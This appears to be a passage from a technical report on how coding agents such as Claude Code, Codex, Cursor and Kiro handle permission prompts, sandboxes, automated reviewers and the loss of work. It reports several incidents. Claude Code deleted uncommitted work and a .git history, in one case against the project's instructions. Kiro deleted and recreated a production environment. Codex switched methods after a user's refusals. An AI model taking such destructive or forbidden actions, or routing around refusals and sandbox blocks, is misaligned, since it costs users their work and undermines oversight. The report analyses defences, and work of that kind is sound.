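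Finally, each approval should cover a limited scope, such as one folder or one website, as Zed's requests for specific privileges already do. Refusals need a clear scope too. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with another method. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new method complied with the refusals. A prompt could let the user refuse either one command or a whole approach, such as any method that requires reading a password file.

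Rehearsing a command works only for changes that the harness can reverse. The harness can restore a container after a bad build script, but it can't delete a live database as a test and then bring it back. For actions on remote services, the prompt can show only a predicted result unless the service offers a preview, and mistakenly approving one of these actions often does the most harm.

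## What users do with the defaults they are given

A restrictive default protects users only while they keep it. In August 2026, Anthropic published figures on how Claude Code users had changed their permission settings by June. At that time, users still had to approve most shell commands by default, and many had found ways to stop the approval prompts. It is less clear whether they would remove a sandbox as readily.

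### What Anthropic's figures count

Of Claude Code's active terminal users, 49.5% had written at least one rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A rule can allow just `npm test`, but many were far broader. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter runs whatever program the agent writes.

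Anthropic doesn't say what the 5% and 43% are shares of. If they are shares of all active terminal users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows nearly anything (48% of users, out of the 49.5% who wrote any rule). If they are shares of the people who wrote rules, about 24% of users wrote such a rule. Either way the group is large, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

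Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Someone who once stopped the prompts for `npm test` counts the same as someone who always works in bypass mode, so 62% is an upper limit on the share who had ever used bypass mode.

Users began 25% of interactive sessions in bypass mode. This figure counts sessions, so heavy users affect it more. If 10 users each started 30 sessions in bypass mode and 90 others each started 10 sessions with prompts, 25% of sessions would begin in bypass mode, but only 10% of users would have started them. Some of the actual bypass sessions presumably ran inside containers, where Anthropic recommends the mode.

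Developers sound more cautious when they describe their own habits. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. This is compatible with Anthropic's figures if a minority of heavy users runs most of the bypass sessions. Some respondents may also have written a broad allow rule without thinking of it as autopilot.

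UpGuard (2026), a security company, counted the rules in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had put in public GitHub repositories. It found that 22.2% of the files allowed the deletion command `rm` with any arguments, 19.7% allowed any `git push` and 14.5% allowed any Python command. The file-search command `find`, which also has an option that runs other programs, appeared in 29.0%.

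Developers normally keep these files out of public repositories, so UpGuard's sample may overrepresent careless or inexperienced people. The users also may not have come up with the rules themselves. UpGuard notes that Claude Code may suggest a rule that covers a command with any arguments, so some of the excess breadth comes from the product's design.

### Do people reject protection or interruptions?

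One explanation is that people remove any protection that slows them down, so they would soon remove a default sandbox, as they did the prompts. Another is that constant prompts are unusually tiresome, and people would keep a less intrusive default for longer.

Some evidence supports the pessimistic explanation. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found in February 2026 that new users auto-approved everything in about 20% of their sessions. Some of them had probably made that choice before they had much time to tire of the prompts.

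People who loosen one safeguard don't seem to add others. Wu and colleagues tested whether the autonomy developers gave their agents in each of 11 activities was related to their use of each of several safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access. None of the 110 comparisons showed a significant link. This makes it harder to assume that developers who turn off permission prompts have set up a container instead.

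In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and 22.4% refused to give blanket permission. These developers seem to value a boundary even when they dislike being asked for permission. Cursor saw users put whole shells such as `zsh` on their allowlists and responded by building a sandbox instead of a more detailed list. It later reported that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

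UpGuard also found that only 1.1% of the settings files contained a rule forbidding anything, although users had added many permissions to the same files. This is what one would expect if people change a setting only when it interrupts them. It suggests that users might leave a protection on if it doesn't interrupt them, but that few will turn on one that is off by default.

Users may be more likely to keep prompts on if they see fewer of them. In a simple model, each prompt has a one in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of making the user turn prompts off for good. After 600 prompts, about 55% of users would still have them on. With 40% fewer prompts, about 70% would, and with only 20 prompts, 98% would. A block that stops urgent work probably drives away more people than a routine question does, so a sandbox that seldom asks could still lose users if it often breaks their builds.

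### How many people switch a sandbox on or off

The best test would compare the share of users who turn off a sandbox that starts on with the share who turn on one that starts off. No such figures appear to be public, either for the OpenAI, Cursor and Zed sandboxes, which are on by default, or for Claude Code's, which is off by default.

Trębacz and colleagues say that frustrated Codex users switch to full access but don't say how many. They report that, by April 2026, most of the Codex desktop app's token usage inside OpenAI came from sessions with the automated reviewer, which keeps the sandbox on. That is weak evidence of what users would choose freely, because OpenAI restricts which settings its staff can use. On Cursor's forum, a user in the thread *Deep dive on sandbox* called the sandbox "a useless obstacle" and asked the company to remove it, but one complaint doesn't show how common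 that opinion is.

The closest thing to a count of sandbox use is a survey of 68 people who use coding agents, reported in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026). Of these, 26 were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. Among the 35, 21 had never considered it and 9 thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort for their work.

Prasakis recruited respondents through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and a Georgia Tech course, and a third of them worked in security. The survey was also groundwork for Prasakis's own sandbox, and Prasakis treats the results as anecdotal. The results probably overstate how many developers use a sandbox. Even so, most respondents without one had not deliberately decided against it, so a default could protect them without overriding a decision.

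Of the 33 people who had ever used a sandbox, 7 had stopped, or about a fifth. Common complaints across all 33 were difficulty getting network connections to work, rebuilding a familiar setup inside the sandbox and sharing files with the host. Many of these people had presumably gone to some trouble to get a sandbox, so people who are given one without asking might give it up more readily.

### What research on defaults can predict

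Psychologists and economists have long found that people tend to keep the default. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they had to opt out, 82% remained donors, and with no default, 79% chose to donate.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of default effects. On average, the default moved choices by about two thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.68, 95% CI 0.53 to 0.83). By a common conversion, if 50% of people chose a protection when they had to opt in, about 77% would have it when they had to opt out. The effect varied widely between studies and tended to be larger when people took the default as a recommendation.

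The average effect of defaults probably overstates what a default can do for coding agents. People often make a choice such as organ donation once and then forget about it. A Claude Code user in Manual mode was prompted many times a day, and some prompts offered an option that weakened the default. Inertia helps keep a sandbox on while it runs in the background, but only until it blocks something the user needs.

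Expertise may further weaken the effect of a default. Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues (2012) tested a default on environmental economists at a conference, who could pay to offset the carbon emissions from their travel. The preset option made no significant difference to what they chose. A default may have just as little influence on a programmer who has thought about sandboxes. But a programmer can be experienced without having thought about this decision, as the 21 people who had never considered a sandbox suggest.

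#### The precedent of Windows User Account Control

People can leave a security default on even when it irritates them, at least among the general public. Microsoft introduced User Account Control in Windows Vista, which went on general sale in 2007. The feature asked users to confirm before a program could make changes that needed administrator rights, and it soon became notorious for interrupting people. Yet in 2008 Microsoft's David Cross said 88% of Vista users still had it on.

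People who kept the feature on didn't necessarily use it well. Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) studied 45 Windows users and found that 69% didn't apply it correctly. The 88% is therefore a measure of how long the setting lasted, and a much weaker measure of how many people it protected.

The comparison with coding agents is limited because turning off the Vista feature meant finding a control panel and restarting the computer, whereas a Claude Code user could click "don't ask again" in the prompt itself. Most Vista users also had less reason to turn it off, since they weren't trying to leave a program working alone for hours.

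Windows 7 reduced the number of permission prompts, partly by letting many of Microsoft's own programs gain administrator rights without a prompt. Attackers then found ways to make those trusted programs run their code. An allow rule for Python has a similar weakness, because Python can run whatever code the agent gives it.

### What each way of opting out preserves

Some users will always want to switch away from a safe default, so it matters how long their choice lasts and how much protection it removes. The table compares the main arrangements.

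| Way of opting out | What the user can still choose | What protection remains |
| :- | :- | :- |
| For one command | Exceptions, one at a time | The sandbox still covers every other command |
| For one session | Unrestricted work on the current task | The default returns in the next session |
| Permanently | Unrestricted work with no further effort | Only limits that the user can't turn off, if there are any |
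| Through a setting whose name contains a warning | Anything the setting allows | No technical protection, though the user sees the vendor's opinion |
| Only inside a container | Anything within the container | Files and credentials outside it stay protected |
| Only with an administrator's permission | Whatever the employer allows | The default holds even if the employee is tired of it |

#### One command, one session or permanently

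A one-time exception for a single command removes the least protection. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the model in Claude Code requests one by retrying a failed command with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter. Users can also permanently exclude a command from the sandbox, which Anthropic suggests for `docker` because it doesn't work inside the sandbox. Docker's socket gives so much access that this exclusion removes more protection than it appears to. If a tool only needs to write to one extra folder, Anthropic recommends allowing writes to that folder instead of excluding the tool.

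How long an opt-out lasts can matter as much as how often users opt out. Suppose users opt out in one session in ten. If the default returns at the start of each session, 90% of sessions remain protected. If every opt-out is permanent, about half of users have lost the protection after seven sessions.

Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor remembers a user's choice of Manual or auto mode for later conversations but applies a choice of bypass mode only to the current one, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. This is a sensible restriction, though users in the terminal can make bypass mode permanent by saving it in their own settings. Codex offers a compromise. Users can save a group of settings under a name and select it when they start, OpenAI explains, so they avoid retyping the options but still choose them each time.

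Temporary permissions can also last longer than they seem to. *How Agents Ask for Permission* found that approvals in Claude Cowork don't carry over to a new session but still apply when the user reopens an old one. A user who returns to a session after a month may have forgotten what they approved in it.

Opting out should also be the user's decision. A downloaded project can contain settings for Claude Code, but the handbook says these settings can't turn on bypass or auto mode. Otherwise a malicious project could opt its users out.

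#### Warnings and containers

A warning in a setting's name leaves every option available but makes the choice harder to mistake for a routine one. Research on defaults gives some reason to expect a small benefit, since a name such as `danger-full-access` makes the vendor's recommendation clear. But a quarter of Claude Code sessions began in bypass mode, even though the best-known option for starting it is called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The share might have been higher with a milder name, and no public figures show how many people the warning deters. The warning also stops being effective once someone saves the option in a script and no longer has to type it.

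Users keep more protection if they allow full access only inside a container. OpenAI advises users to turn off Codex's own sandbox inside a container that is meant to serve as the security boundary, partly because the two can conflict. It warns that a malicious project could still steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials, and recommends this setup only for trusted projects.

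But this is only advice, and the same Codex option works on an ordinary laptop. A harness could check for a container before accepting the option, though a determined user could probably get around the check. Barbaste and colleagues recommend keeping some fixed limits in place even in YOLO mode, which would also help people who ignore the advice.

#### Settings locked by an administrator

An employer can take the decision away from individual developers. Anthropic lets administrators enforce Claude Code's sandbox for every developer and stop the program from starting if the sandbox isn't available. The *Claude Code Settings Builder* describes another setting, which blocks bypass mode. In Cursor, enterprise administrators can impose lists of permitted and forbidden websites on all sandboxed sessions.

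Employees may be able to loosen restrictions that an administrator has only partly locked. In Claude Code, a user's own settings generally rank lowest, but Anthropic says that permission rules from different levels are combined, so an employee could still add a rule that allows every Python command in Manual mode. PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* lists a setting that prevents this by applying only the administrator's rules. Lists of writable folders are also combined, so employees and project settings can add to a list that the administrator meant to keep short.

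Locking a setting protects people who would otherwise turn the restriction off, but it also restricts people with a good reason to work differently. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. A single company-wide setting will therefore feel wrong to some staff, and a frustrated employee may switch to an agent the company doesn't manage.

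Employers can reduce that risk by locking fewer settings. Garner Health used its administrator settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, according to Anthropic, which presents it as a satisfied customer. An employer that also wants isolation could require the sandbox and block bypass mode, while letting developers add the folders and websites their projects need. Developers would still make most project-specific choices, but a tired developer could no longer remove the whole boundary with one click.

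## What restrictions cost in interrupted and lost work

People often loosen an agent's restrictions because the restrictions keep interrupting their work. Without those restrictions, though, an agent can wipe out days of work with one command. A fair comparison of defaults has to count both the time lost to interruptions and the work an agent could destroy.

### How agents lose progress

An agent that reaches a permission prompt does nothing until somebody answers. If an hour of work raises six prompts and the user takes five minutes to answer each one, the task takes 90 minutes, a third of it spent waiting. If the user has gone to bed, a single prompt can stop the work until morning.

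A sandbox can also block a command that the task needs. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of Codex sandboxes that blocked the test programs Vitest and Jest on a Mac, and of others that blocked the graphics processor, which most machine-learning work depends on. Later versions may have fixed these faults. Until such faults are fixed, the agent can't check its work, and it may mistake a permission error for a bug and change correct code.

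Repeated blocks can end a session. Files the agent has saved survive, but the user has to restart the work, and a new session may have to repeat much of the investigation.

An agent can also lose work if its isolated environment is temporary. Deleting a container erases everything in it except files in folders shared with the host, so installed tools, downloaded data and the results of a long calculation can all disappear.

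The remaining kind of loss comes from too few limits. Git protects only committed work, and commands such as `git reset --hard` and `git restore` can discard the rest. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, Claude Code destroyed two days of uncommitted work this way. In another, it deleted three days of work that the user had set aside with `git stash`, although the project's instructions prohibited the command. It also deleted 11 hours of output from an image-recognition job while the user slept, then restarted the job.

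A sandbox doesn't necessarily stop an agent from deleting uncommitted work. In the forum thread *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, Cursor's staff confirmed that the agent had removed a user's uncommitted changes and called it a known issue. Cursor's macOS rules, published in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026), protect Git's configuration and hooks but leave the rest of the `.git` folder writable. Codex makes the `.git` folder read-only, which should stop `git reset --hard` because that command has to update files there. In both cases, an agent can still overwrite the user's source code directly.

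Agents can destroy their own work too. In *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, a Cursor user reported that several subagents edited the same folder at once and overwrote each other's changes. The attempt to recover then wiped earlier uncommitted work.

These losses give a rough idea of how much interruption is worth tolerating. A restriction that takes five minutes a day adds up to about 17 hours over 200 working days, roughly the same as a single loss of two days' work. Preventing one such loss a year would therefore make up for that time, but only if the restriction actually stops this kind of accident.

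### When a false block ends the run

An automated reviewer removes most of the waiting but sometimes blocks harmless actions. The rate was 0.4% in Anthropic's March test on its employees' work. Consider a long run in which 200 harmless actions go to the reviewer, and assume that each has the same 0.4% chance of a false block, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false block is:

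1 − 0.996^200 ≈ 0.55

If any block ended the run, a reviewer's mistake would cause about 55% of these runs to fail. If the agent is allowed to try another way, a run needs an average of only 200 × 0.004 = 0.8 retries, assuming each retry succeeds. Anthropic gives essentially this reason for letting Claude continue after a block.

The independence assumption matters more once the agent can retry. Claude Code goes back to prompting the user after three blocks in a row. If false blocks were independent, three in a row would occur in about one run in 80,000. But a reviewer that misinterprets the user's request will probably block the next attempt too. If each retry had a 50% chance of another false block (an invented figure), about 18% of runs would reach three in a row, and an unattended run would then stall until someone responded.

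Two hundred reviewed actions is also a lot for an ordinary session, since Claude Code doesn't review most reads or edits within the project. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the payroll company Gusto contained a block. Under the same assumptions, a session would have a 10% chance of a false block after only 26 reviewed actions. Some of Gusto's blocks were presumably correct, so the share of its sessions with a false block was probably below 10%.

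### How much less often agents stop

Several vendors have published figures on interruptions. The last column converts each figure into the approximate amount of work or time between stops, compared with the older arrangement.

| Source | Comparison | Reported result | Gain between stops |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Claude Code with and without its sandbox, in internal use | 84% fewer permission prompts | About 6 times |
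| Haugland, February 2026 | Cursor agents with and without a sandbox | 40% fewer stops | About 1.7 times |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Codex with automated review and with manual approval | About 200 times fewer stops for approval | About 200 times |
| Vorwerck, August 2026 | Claude Code with automated review and under its previous default | 9 times longer between interruptions | 9 times |

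All four sources are by employees of companies that sell these products, and none gives a sample size for its comparison. The figures also have different starting points. A Cursor user who had already put many commands on an allowlist had fewer interruptions left to remove than a Claude Code user who approved nearly everything by hand. The table therefore can't show which product interrupts people least.

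OpenAI's figure is at least consistent with its sample of 10,000 actions, in which the reviewer cut stops from 720 to three, a 240-fold reduction.

Even a large reduction in prompts may not be enough for unattended work. Suppose an overnight run would normally raise ten prompts, and a sandbox has an 84% chance of removing each one independently. The chance of removing all ten is 0.84^10, or about 17%, so about five runs in six would still stop to wait for approval. To avoid this, the harness needs to refuse the action and let the agent continue.

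Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m., and the engineer found three pull requests waiting that morning. The engineer said that only auto mode makes such work possible, but Willison's experiments suggest that an agent in bypass mode inside a container can also work all night.

#### Do fewer interruptions mean more work?

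Anthropic reports that people on its Team and Enterprise plans who use automated review ship about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't say how it chose the comparison group or whether the two groups shipped similar numbers beforehand.

People who chose automated review when it was optional may have been more productive already. They may use agents more heavily, run several at once, or work on projects with good automated tests. For example, suppose automated review has no effect on output, heavy users ship 20 pull requests a month, and light users ship 10. If heavy users make up half of the people with automated review and a fifth of the others, the two groups average 15 and 12 pull requests. The first group ships 25% more only because it has a larger share of heavy users.

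Pull requests also vary in size and quality, and someone still has to review them. Fewer interruptions plausibly help people get more done, but we can't tell from the 25% figure how much of the difference automated review caused. A better test would randomly assign developers to work with or without the setting and count the completed work still in use a month later.

### How strict limits affect finished tasks

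An agent that seldom stops may still fail because it can't reach what it needs. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested this directly with 12 combinations of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public set of 89 command-line tasks. They ran each task three times under each of three settings:

- In the open setting, the agent had full administrator rights, a writable disk and unrestricted internet access.
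- In the ordinary-user setting, it lost the administrator rights but kept the rest.
- In the strict setting, it could also write only to a few working folders and connect only to sites on a list of 205 domains.

The agents weren't told about the limits and couldn't ask for more access.

Every combination did worse under the strict setting than under the open one. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest increase in cost, so counting only finished tasks would have missed most of the strict setting's effect on it.

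Seven tasks were impossible because they required something the strict rules prohibited. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Agents seldom gave up early. In about 59% of the additional failures they ran out of time, and in 37% they ended with a wrong solution. In one task, the agents in all 12 combinations installed a statistics program and calculated the right answers, but every attempt failed because a second process couldn't find the installation.

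Restrictions can raise the cost of a task even when the agent succeeds. Davidovich and colleagues ran one compilation task 100 times under both the open and strict settings, using GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex. The success rate stayed at about 84%, but the median cost nearly tripled. When the limits blocked the usual method, agents typically built the missing tools from source code or looked for substitutes.

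These results probably overstate how much a sandbox would hurt an agent's results on an ordinary laptop. Of the 7.4 points lost on the 82 possible tasks, 5.6 came from removing administrator rights, which a coding agent usually doesn't have anyway. The file and network limits accounted for the other 1.8. A real user could also approve an exception. But the test allowed connections to 205 domains, while Codex and Zed start with no network access, so some tasks would run into a limit sooner.

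The study has other limitations. Accomplish AI, which employs the researchers, paid for it. With three attempts per task, small differences between models may be due to chance.

#### Finding the problem before the agent does

Most of the loss occurred on the 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the strict setting. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost was about 2.6 times as high. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, success fell by only two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

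Before giving a project to an agent, the user can run the project's normal build and tests inside the sandbox. If a test program needs a local network connection or a build needs a folder outside the project, the user can grant that access in advance so that the restriction doesn't interrupt the agent halfway through a task.

Agents also do better when they know why a command failed. In the strict setting, runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refused connections. Cursor's engineers similarly saw agents keep repeating a blocked command without changing its permissions. Haugland reports that agents recovered much better after the harness began naming the restriction responsible and, in some cases, recommending that they ask for more access. The size of the improvement isn't published. Some of the negative effect that Davidovich and colleagues measured may therefore come from agents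 not knowing what blocked them, and a harness could tell them without loosening the restrictions.

### Keeping work that an agent might destroy

#### Frequent commits

The simplest protection is to commit before an agent starts and at regular intervals while it works. If a destructive command is equally likely at any moment, the average loss is half the time between commits. Committing every half hour instead of every eight hours would therefore reduce the average loss from about four hours of work to about 15 minutes. The agent's harness could make these commits automatically on a temporary branch, and the user could combine them later.

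Git doesn't track some important files. Projects usually exclude passwords, large datasets and generated results, and Git doesn't track anything outside the project. Its history is also vulnerable because it is stored in an ordinary folder. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, Claude Code, running without its sandbox, deleted a project's `.git` folder along with more than 76 commits that existed nowhere else. Pushing commits to another server protects against this, provided the agent can't rewrite the history there.

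Giving each agent a separate copy of the project also helps. An agent that resets its own copy can't discard the user's unfinished edits in another folder, and parallel agents can't overwrite each other's files. The user then has to merge the agents' work, which Git is designed to handle.

In the `git restore` case, Cursor's staff advised the user to commit or stash changes first and to make the agent ask before each terminal command. They also suggested a written instruction against destructive Git commands, but admitted that it wouldn't guarantee anything. Requiring approval for every command interrupts the user for many harmless commands to catch a few dangerous ones. Claude Code's reviewer now blocks several destructive Git commands unless the user has asked to discard local work, which interrupts far fewer harmless actions.

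#### Checkpoints

A checkpoint can save work without adding a commit to the project's history. Cursor stores its checkpoints on the user's computer, separately from Git, according to its staff in the thread *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*. The user who started the thread had lost changes to more than 25 files during a session of about two and a half hours. Staff suspected an editor bug and said that `git stash pop` should restore the changes. An approval prompt for the agent's commands would not have prevented the loss if the editor itself ran the Git commands.

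Checkpoints can also fail. Zhong and colleagues' reports include two cases involving Cline, another coding agent. In one, a damaged checkpoint store disabled checkpoints in every project. In the other, Cline was interrupted after temporarily renaming the `.git` folder, which left the project without its history. A Codex user also found that undo didn't work after the agent overwrote a research document. Restoring a test file is a sensible check before relying on any of these features.

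#### Storage that outlives the environment

Temporary environments need permanent storage for their results. A local container can share one folder with the host, and a cloud agent can push its code to a branch on another server. A program running a long calculation should save intermediate results so that it can resume from the latest one if it is stopped.

Permanent storage is safe only if the agent can't delete everything in it. The 11 hours of image-recognition output would have survived if the job had copied its results to a place where the agent could add files but not remove them. A shared project folder remains after the container is gone, but so does any damage the agent does to it.

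### How YoloFS stages an agent's changes

Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS that lets agents work freely on files while delaying the permanent changes. It sits between the agent's commands and the real disk. In the earlier example of `cargo build` and a malicious dependency, it would work like this:

1. The harness sends the command through YoloFS, which presents the whole disk as usual. No prompt appears for the command itself.
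2. When the build changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original alone. The command sees the new version, as if the change had really happened.
3. When the dependency tries to read the user's SSH key, YoloFS pauses that access and asks the user about the specific file. The user can allow or deny it once, or make a rule for later. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies the request and the command continues.
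4. After the command finishes, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted, along with any access it refused.
5. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another dependency. YoloFS keeps the abandoned snapshots, so the agent can also undo a mistaken return.
6. At the end of the session, the user reviews the combined changes and decides whether to apply them to the real disk. The agent can't make that decision.

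Sandlock and YoloFS both hold back file changes, but YoloFS also takes a snapshot for each command, so the agent can undo one mistake without losing the rest of the session.

#### Tests with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code-formatting script also deleted documentation. Claude noticed the deletions in YoloFS's list, restored the previous snapshot and then read the script to find the cause. It did something similar in 8 of the 11 tasks, without being told to look for damage.

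In the other three cases, Claude accepted the harmful changes because they seemed to fit the task. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. Claude saw this but treated it as normal. The real files were not affected in any of the 11 cases, because the changes still needed the user's approval.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one task, by asking the user before continuing. Codex asked to run the command outside its sandbox in every task, but its prompts didn't reveal the hidden damage.

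The comparison shows that agents can use information about a command's effects, but the sample was small, and the result of 8 out of 11 has a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 90%. The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. In a separate speed test, the researchers built the Linux kernel on YoloFS. The final step applied more than 100,000 changed files and took only 3.5 extra seconds, but no user could inspect that many files one by one. The final review could become another prompt that people approve without reading unless the software hides routine build output and highlights unusual changes.

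#### Tests on routine work

Claude Code also attempted 112 simple tasks, such as reading, copying or deleting a file. It succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, Claude Code needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9. Within the project folder, the average fell from 0.8 to zero because YoloFS could reverse any changes there.

Codex matched YoloFS, with a 100% success rate and 0.4 interruptions per task. YoloFS's advantage over Codex's sandbox is therefore that it can undo damage; these tests don't show that it interrupts people less. Each test also involved only one file operation, and a program automatically approved every request, so the tests can't show whether YoloFS helps people make better decisions or complete longer tasks.

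YoloFS currently runs only on Linux. Its designers have connected it to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini, but users of other harnesses would have to connect it themselves.

### What undo can't reverse

Restoring an earlier snapshot can't take back an SSH key that a command has sent to an attacker. The user has to replace the key and check whether anyone has used it. YoloFS therefore asks the user before a command reads a sensitive file, but lets commands change ordinary project files without asking.

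Calls to outside services have the same problem. A filesystem can't unsend an email, recover money spent on cloud computers or restore rows deleted from a remote database. It may not even be able to undo changes to a database on the same laptop. If the database server was already running outside YoloFS, a command could make it delete records directly from the real disk.

Staging file changes can replace many permission prompts because mistakes do little harm until the user applies the changes. Access to passwords and outside services must still be restricted before a command runs, even if that sometimes stops the agent's work. Some of these services offer a way to undo changes, such as a delay before deletion, but the agent's harness can't rely on it.

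## Who is responsible when an agent does damage

Safeguards can't prevent all damage, and when they fail, somebody has to bear the loss. An outage at Amazon in December 2025 shows how hard it can be to agree on who should bear it.

### The Kiro outage

According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people told the Financial Times that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes in mid-December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers running them. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval for the changes, though AWS would normally require it.

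Amazon replied that the cause was misconfigured access controls, which it called user error, "not AI". The company said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also rejected the newspaper's claim that AI tools had caused a second AWS outage. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action.

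Amazon then required peer review for access to production systems. The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. If Kiro did, both accounts can be true. The engineer's role allowed too much, and Kiro used that access for a drastic fix that a careful engineer might well have avoided. A narrower role or a less drastic fix would have prevented the outage, and a colleague's objection might have too. Since each could have prevented all of the damage, there is no obvious way to divide the blame.

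Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have caused the same outage. It also said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. The Decoder wrote that blaming the user was hard to reconcile with adding safeguards only after the outage. The new peer-review rule suggests that Amazon's procedures had a gap, which neither the engineer nor the agent could have closed for the whole company. The rule doesn't show that Kiro was at fault, because peer review catches human mistakes too.

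Amazon's point about the default is hard to confirm from Kiro's documentation. Kiro's *Autopilot* page, from August 2026, describes a default mode for the editor in which Kiro can edit files and run commands without asking at each step, though users can set rules that force a prompt. An undated Kiro page describes a default that requires approval for every command. The pages may describe different versions, and neither shows how the engineer had configured Kiro in December. Even if Kiro did ask for approval, the prompt wouldn't have reduced the role's permissions.

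Amazon sold Kiro, employed the engineer and ran the damaged service, so it was to some extent choosing which part of itself to blame. In other cases these roles usually belong to separate companies, and each has a reason to blame the others, as PocketOS and its cloud host did.

### What vendors will fix and what they leave to users

Vendors' security policies separate the faults they will fix from the risks they leave to users. When Plaskett began the NCC Group review, it was hard to tell which attacks vendors would treat as vulnerabilities and which as part of the design. The review found that users are generally responsible for the environment the agent runs in. Vendors are responsible for protecting files outside the project and making the sandbox and network limits work.

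Responsibility often depends on whether the user has accepted a dialog that asks if they trust a project folder. Any attacker's code that runs before the user grants trust counts as a vulnerability. For example, Claude Code versions before 2.1.90 could run a file named `reg.exe` from a downloaded project before the user had answered, so an attacker only had to put a malicious program with that name in the project. If the user accepts the dialog and the project's settings then launch a malicious script, vendors consider that the user's own risk.

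Cursor's desktop editor has this dialog off by default, so a user can take on the risk of a malicious project without being asked. The vendor's choice of default therefore affects which losses the vendor can later call the user's responsibility.

Even after the user has trusted a project, vendors fix bugs that make it possible to escape the sandbox, skip a required prompt or overwrite the agent's protected settings. A prompt that displays something different from what will run is also a flaw. But a prompt can accurately show `make clean && make` without revealing that the command will delete the source code. Under this division of responsibility, the user would probably bear that loss.

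Users are normally responsible for damage in bypass mode too, because the mode is working as intended. Under Pi's security policy, users are responsible for even more, because the policy generally treats Pi's lack of a sandbox as out of scope.

Amazon tells users in Kiro's *Security considerations*, "You are responsible for all actions performed by Kiro." It also warns that Kiro may interpret requests in unexpected ways. For example, Kiro might delete important settings when asked to "clean up old files", or shut down rented servers when asked to optimise them. Amazon advises users not to turn off confirmation prompts in production. These warnings are useful, but they also show that Amazon can foresee such mistakes.

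These statements describe the help users can expect from a vendor. They are documentation and bug-reporting rules, so they don't settle who must pay for the damage. Terms of service usually have more legal force because the user agrees to them as a contract, but some laws override them.

### EU rules on secure defaults

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its first annex, quoted in cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, requires a "secure by default configuration" based on an assessment of the product's risks. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise only for a tailor-made product.

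This requirement doesn't apply yet. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), most of the act takes effect on 11 December 2027, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since 11 September 2026, however, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem.

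A commercial coding agent that users install and that connects to a model online seems to fall within the EU Cyber Resilience Act. Mondaq's *Does The EU Cyber Resilience Act Apply To Your Product?* explains that the act also covers a cloud service if the manufacturer develops it and the product needs it for one of its functions. The act excludes software that a company builds only for its own staff, as well as standalone web applications, so an agent that people use only in a browser might be exempt. However, Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) warns that the boundary for online services is unsettled. Products on the market before the December 2027 deadline don't have to meet the security requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later, but the reporting duties still apply to them.

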